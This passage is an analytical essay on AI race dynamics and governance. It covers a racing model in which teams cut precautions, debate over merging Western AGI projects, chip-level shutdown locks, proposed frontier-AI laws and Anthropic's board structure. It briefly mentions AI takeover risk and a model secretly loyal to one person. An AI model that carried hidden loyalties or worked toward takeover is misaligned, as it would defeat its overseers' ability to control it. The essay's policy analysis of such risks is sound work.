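Suppose there are two teams, μ and e are both 1, and neither team knows how capable anyone is. If both choose complete safety, each has an even chance of winning and an expected value of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5%, and its expected value rises to about 0.54 (0.595 × 0.9). The other team can make the same calculation, and both keep cutting until they reach a safety of 0.5. They stop there because a team that cut further, to 0.4, would lower its expected value from 0.25 to 0.24. The race now ends in disaster half the time, and each team's expected value is half what it would have been if both had chosen complete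 safety.

In general, when nobody knows anyone's capability, the chance of disaster is

1 − μ/(en)

where n is the number of teams, or zero if μ is at least as large as en. The table gives the results with μ at 1.

| Teams | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% | 50% |

The formula contains the number of teams and their enmity only as a product, so halving the enmity improves safety as much as halving the number of teams. Five teams that don't much mind losing to each other are as safe as a single team with nobody to race. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams, but also building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims, so concentration is only one of the remedies even in a model built to show the danger of racing.

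Knowledge of capability generally makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ at 2, both teams choose complete safety if neither knows any team's capability, including its own. If each knows only its own, weak teams skimp on precautions to make up for their weakness, and the chance of disaster is 33%. If each also knows the other's, the chance is 42%. The leader then sets its safety at its lead divided by the enmity, so a leader that is only 0.3 ahead runs a 70% risk of disaster. However, open knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and precautions slow a team down a lot. Extra teams can also reduce the risk when capability matters far more than precautions, because a weak team that skimps on precautions is then less likely to win. With μ at 10, an enmity of 1 and private knowledge, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

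By this account, the leading American AI companies are in an uncomfortable position. Public rankings show roughly how capable each one is, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says they are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

In the model, precautions only slow a team down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that they can also help a company compete. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top, and admits that it works best for the leading company and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic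 draws its rivals into the race to develop AI as well as the race to the top, which is a bad tradeoff if even the best company's precautions are inadequate.

The model also leaves out what the winner does with its power. A safe victory counts as a full success for the winner and harms the losers only through e. So the model can be used to show that a merger would reduce racing, but not that it would be wise.

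### One Western project or several

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024) compares a future in which the West combines its AGI development with one in which several projects continue. It looks at racing, the concentration of power and information security.

Merging Western AI projects would reduce racing within the West, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can still compete, and governments can limit racing between separate companies through regulation. Competition also gives companies reasons to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish their safety research. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling Western compute might give the United States a longer lead, which it could use to proceed more slowly. But China might merge its own projects in response, and a large government project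 might be bureaucratic and slow. If politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they might also find it hard to halt development when a halt was most needed.

It is much clearer that a single project would concentrate power. It would have more resources than any of the companies it replaced, and fewer outside experts would be able to spot wrongdoing, such as a model secretly loyal to one person. Without competitors, it would have less reason to sell its best AI widely or cheaply. It would also work more closely with the US government, which is led by one president, so the two centres of power would nearly merge. The founders could build in checks, or let other companies adapt and sell the project's models. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such rules would last, because a monopoly, unlike a company with competitors, does not have to serve its customers to survive, so only its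 own promises would hold it to the rules.

Merging AI development into one project could strengthen or weaken information security. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to spend on them, but it would be a more valuable target, and China might attack it earlier and harder. If it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies had between them. The government could help several companies secure their models without merging them, or require them to.

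Hadshar and Davidson of Forethought tentatively think that merging AI projects would be bad on balance because it would concentrate power, but they stress how uncertain they are. They also think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement, merged or separate, matters more than the number of projects.

Someone who expects AI to take over unless developers slow down will find this too relaxed. Hadshar and Davidson acknowledge the objection. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many people do, and they didn't model the trade-off. A rough version is easy to write down. Suppose merging would remove a fraction r of the takeover risk and add k to the chance of a permanent dictatorship. If the two outcomes are equally bad, merging is worthwhile when the takeover risk is greater than

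k/r

If merging removed a fifth of the takeover risk and added five percentage points to the risk of dictatorship, it would do more good than harm only if the takeover risk was above 25% to begin with, assuming the two outcomes are equally bad. For someone who thinks a dictatorship is only half as bad as a takeover, the threshold would be 12.5%.

Part of the disagreement is about how likely a takeover is. But Hadshar and Davidson also doubt that r is much above zero, since a merger could make the race with China worse. If they are right, a higher estimate of the takeover risk doesn't help the case for merging, because a merger would barely reduce that risk.

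### What a dominant project does to everyone else

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who commented on drafts of Hadshar and Davidson's paper, objects to a single dominant project on moral grounds as well. He compares it to the One Ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its owner power over everyone else. He thinks a project wrongs other people by gathering enough power to take over the world, even if its leaders mean well and treat everyone kindly afterwards. People would live well only as long as the project allowed it, like slaves with a generous master. Selling useful products or persuading people to share your values doesn't wrong them in this way, because they can refuse.

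He also has a practical worry that most people behave decently partly because they depend on others with about as much power, and that someone who no longer needs anybody's cooperation loses that restraint. A project with so much power would also attract people who want it for bad reasons. We wouldn't give absolute power to any AI we can now build, and we have little more reason to trust a person with it.

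Cotton-Barratt deliberately argues only one side, and accepts that a single project might be inevitable or the best choice available. His argument is also an incomplete defence of having several projects, since three dominant ones could collude, and three is still very few. A broad coalition of countries would be more legitimate than one company, but he doubts that it could win real consent from citizens during rapid AI progress.

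Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in a November 2023 essay that a single world AI project would dangerously concentrate power, but that having many competing AIs wouldn't guarantee a stable balance between them. He proposed instead an approach he calls d/acc, which speeds up technologies that favour defence, such as vaccines, indoor air filters, more secure software and tools that help people check claims online. He pointed to Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to conquer and helped it keep an unusually decentralised government.

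In the race model's terms, good defences lower enmity. A country that nobody can conquer or infect has less to fear from a rival's success, so it has less reason to cut its own precautions. Drexler's plan for preparing defences in advance relies on a similar idea, but Buterin emphasises spreading them widely more than Drexler does, so that no single organisation has to run them.

Defence may not keep up with attacks. An air filter protects a building from many germs, but a software fix closes only one hole, and AI is already turning published fixes into attacks within months of the best models gaining this ability. In January 2025 Buterin described a fallback for this sort of problem. Large AI chips, but not consumer ones, would stop running unless three international bodies all signed an approval each week. The approval would cover all of these chips or none, so the bodies could give the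 world an extra year or two but couldn't switch off one country's computers and leave another's running. This would limit AI without giving anyone the use of it. However, it would need the chip makers' cooperation, and a country that made its own chips could leave out the approval check.

### Slowing down without merging

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that more than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed by the next day. The statement makes the same point as the race model, that AI may soon automate AI research and every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing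 automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they wanted the ability to slow development, not an immediate pause, and that they disagree with each other about much else.

The letter does not itself centralise control, because it doesn't say who would decide when to slow down or stop. In September, a letter from the lawmakers behind three state AI laws (New York State Assembly, 2026) went further and called on the laboratories to coordinate directly with each other. Two reasons for a government to take part are that competitors who agree to restrict what they produce can break antitrust law, and that a promise can't bind a company that gains by breaking it. The laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling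 us plainly*, found no new laws and no real enforcement by the start of December.

Amodei's November essay proposes a law requiring companies at or near the frontier to assess the risks each time they start training a new model or using it internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee. The government could block a company from training a model, using it internally or releasing it if the risk to the public were unacceptable. Companies would also have to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to help build its successors.

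This would limit autonomy in AI research without merging any companies, and it could also make one company less likely to dominate. In the earlier calculation, a three-month lead gave a 1,000-fold advantage if capability grew tenfold a month. If a rule binding every developer slowed growth to about 3.2-fold a month, the same lead would give about a 32-fold advantage. This avoids the dilemma, because the step that keeps people involved in the research also reduces the power a small lead can bring.

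That result depends on the rule binding everyone who matters. Anthropic has begun alone with an experimental 14-day wait, and it has also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) uses a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate what such steps would achieve.

| Step | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
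|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days' wait, throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland estimates that the six-week postponement has an effect of only two or three days because the rest of the research continues, though this estimate may be slightly too low. All of these estimates are medians with wide ranges, and the one for the longer wait generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model.

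A few months would help, but Lifland thinks researchers need many years to learn how to build superintelligence safely. The American lead over China is far shorter, at six to twelve months according to a figure that Parekh (2026), in *AI*, attributes to Amodei. Lifland would therefore pause AI research now and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is blunter and compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

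Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He and Lifland agree that a government should be able to stop a dangerous training run, but they disagree about how much time safety requires. A longer slowdown needs more countries to take part. These countries must all accept the inspectors, but they don't have to merge their projects.

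Inspection brings back a problem from the race model, in which information about capability raises the risk. A regulator needs some of that information, because it cannot enforce a wait without knowing which models are more capable. Evaluators could reduce the conflict by reporting a company's capabilities only to the regulator and publishing their findings on its precautions. Rivals would then learn that the company was being careful, but not how close behind they were.

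### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. VandeHei and Allen quote him arguing that testing and assessment are fixed costs. If these came to $50 million a year, they would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue of $65 billion, but all the revenue of a start-up with sales of $50 million. The rules would then concentrate development without requiring any companies to merge.

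Whether limiting autonomy concentrates control depends heavily on which companies the rules cover. An Anthropic-written bill that circulated in Congress in October would count a model as frontier if its training took more than 10^25 operations. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks objects that leading models take about 100 times as many. At the chip prices assumed earlier, a training run at the threshold costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford, while a run of 10^27 operations costs about $1.4 billion.

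Raising the threshold would spare the start-ups but exempt more of the capable models. Even the lower threshold would miss Kimi K2.5, which matched Grok 4, and a threshold of 10^27 would also miss Grok 4 and GPT-5. Because followers need so much less computation than leaders to reach the same capability, no fixed amount of it separates dangerous models from harmless ones for long. Testing what a model can do would be more accurate, but it costs money. If a government paid, much of the complaint about fixed costs would no longer apply.

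*Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reproduces a post in which Sacks wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. Kahn (2026) replies in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of trying to create a DMV* that licensing doesn't always lead to regulatory capture, since plenty of industries thrive under safety rules.

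The charge fits some parts of Amodei's plan better than others. Compliance costs favour large companies, but a waiting period favours followers if it applies only to models that advance the frontier, because the leader has to wait while followers keep catching up with whatever they have. Still, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, has good reason to ask whether Amodei should set the pace at all, when his company is winning the race and seeking investors. A rule can benefit both the public and the company that proposed it, and legislators can check whom it favours by asking who would bear each burden.

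Sacks would rely on product liability instead of agency approval, and has told the laboratories that they are free to slow down on their own (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). In the race model, one careful company can achieve little by itself. If one of the two teams in the example returns to complete safety while the other stays at 0.5, the careful team's chance of winning falls from 50% to 12.5%, but the chance of disaster falls only from 50% to about 44%. Liability would apply to both teams, and Amodei wants to keep it in full, but alongside regulation. As with Aguirre's proposal, liability loses its deterrent effect for disasters that cost more than the company is worth.

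The proposals differ in what they would centralise.

| Proposal | Development | Control of what AI does | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Western project | One project | Its leaders, close to the US government | Whatever checks the founders write in |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Unchanged | Unchanged | New international tools, with no holder named |
| Amodei's law | Several companies, perhaps with fewer newcomers | Companies and their users, subject to a veto | Federal agency and licensed testers |
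| Buterin's chip lock | Unchanged until a shutdown | Unchanged until a shutdown | Three international bodies, which must all agree |
| Sacks's liability | Unchanged | Unchanged | Courts, after the harm |

The power to block a training run is narrower than the power to command a model, because it doesn't let an agency use the model to win an election or a war. But officials who can use a veto against one company at a time can offer to lift it in return for a favour. Amodei wants a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland expects disputed judgement calls under any procedure, because so little is known about measuring these risks, but would still rather leave them to the government than to the companies. Buterin's lock avoids the problem because it can't single anyone out, but it stops harmless work as well as dangerous work.

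Oversight can also become concentrated within a country. A Senate draft would let Washington block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A president who didn't want to enforce the federal rules could then leave the whole country without any. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticised Anthropic's draft bill because it would have displaced so much state law. In his essay, published a month later, Amodei says federal law should mostly set a minimum and states should be free to go further.

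### Checks inside one company

Under any of these proposals except a merger, a few companies would still own very powerful systems, so it matters who can overrule the people in charge of them. Anthropic described its arrangement when it filed to go public on 26 October 2026. Fortune reported that month that a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, one share held through a company belonging to the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote, enough to outvote all other shareholders combined.

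This protects the company against pressure from investors who want a faster release. They can sell their shares, but they can't replace the directors or outvote the founders. The people who elect most of the board own no shares in the company, so they wouldn't gain if taking a risk raised the share price. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing their votes.

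The same arrangement protects the founders from nearly everyone else. Their control ends only when fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days, so four could leave and the other three would still have a majority. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended. Customers, rival companies and the public have no vote in either body. The share structure would not stop the founders and trustees from agreeing to keep a dominant model for the company's own use. The trust also cannot make OpenAI or a Chinese laboratory slow down.

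Anthropic's actions in November, less than two weeks after its shares began trading, show that a company with this structure can choose restraint. Besides the wait and the postponement, it paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better safeguards against misuse and began moving more than 100 further staff to safety and security work, according to Parekh. But the chief executive wanted these steps, and the share price rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so neither the trust nor the founders' vote had to overcome resistance. Amodei describes the measures as experiments, which the company can end.

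The checks would matter most if the founders wanted to release a model and the directors chosen by the trust refused. Embedded evaluators could tell outsiders about such a dispute, but without a law like the one Amodei proposes, people outside the company could do little to affect the outcome.
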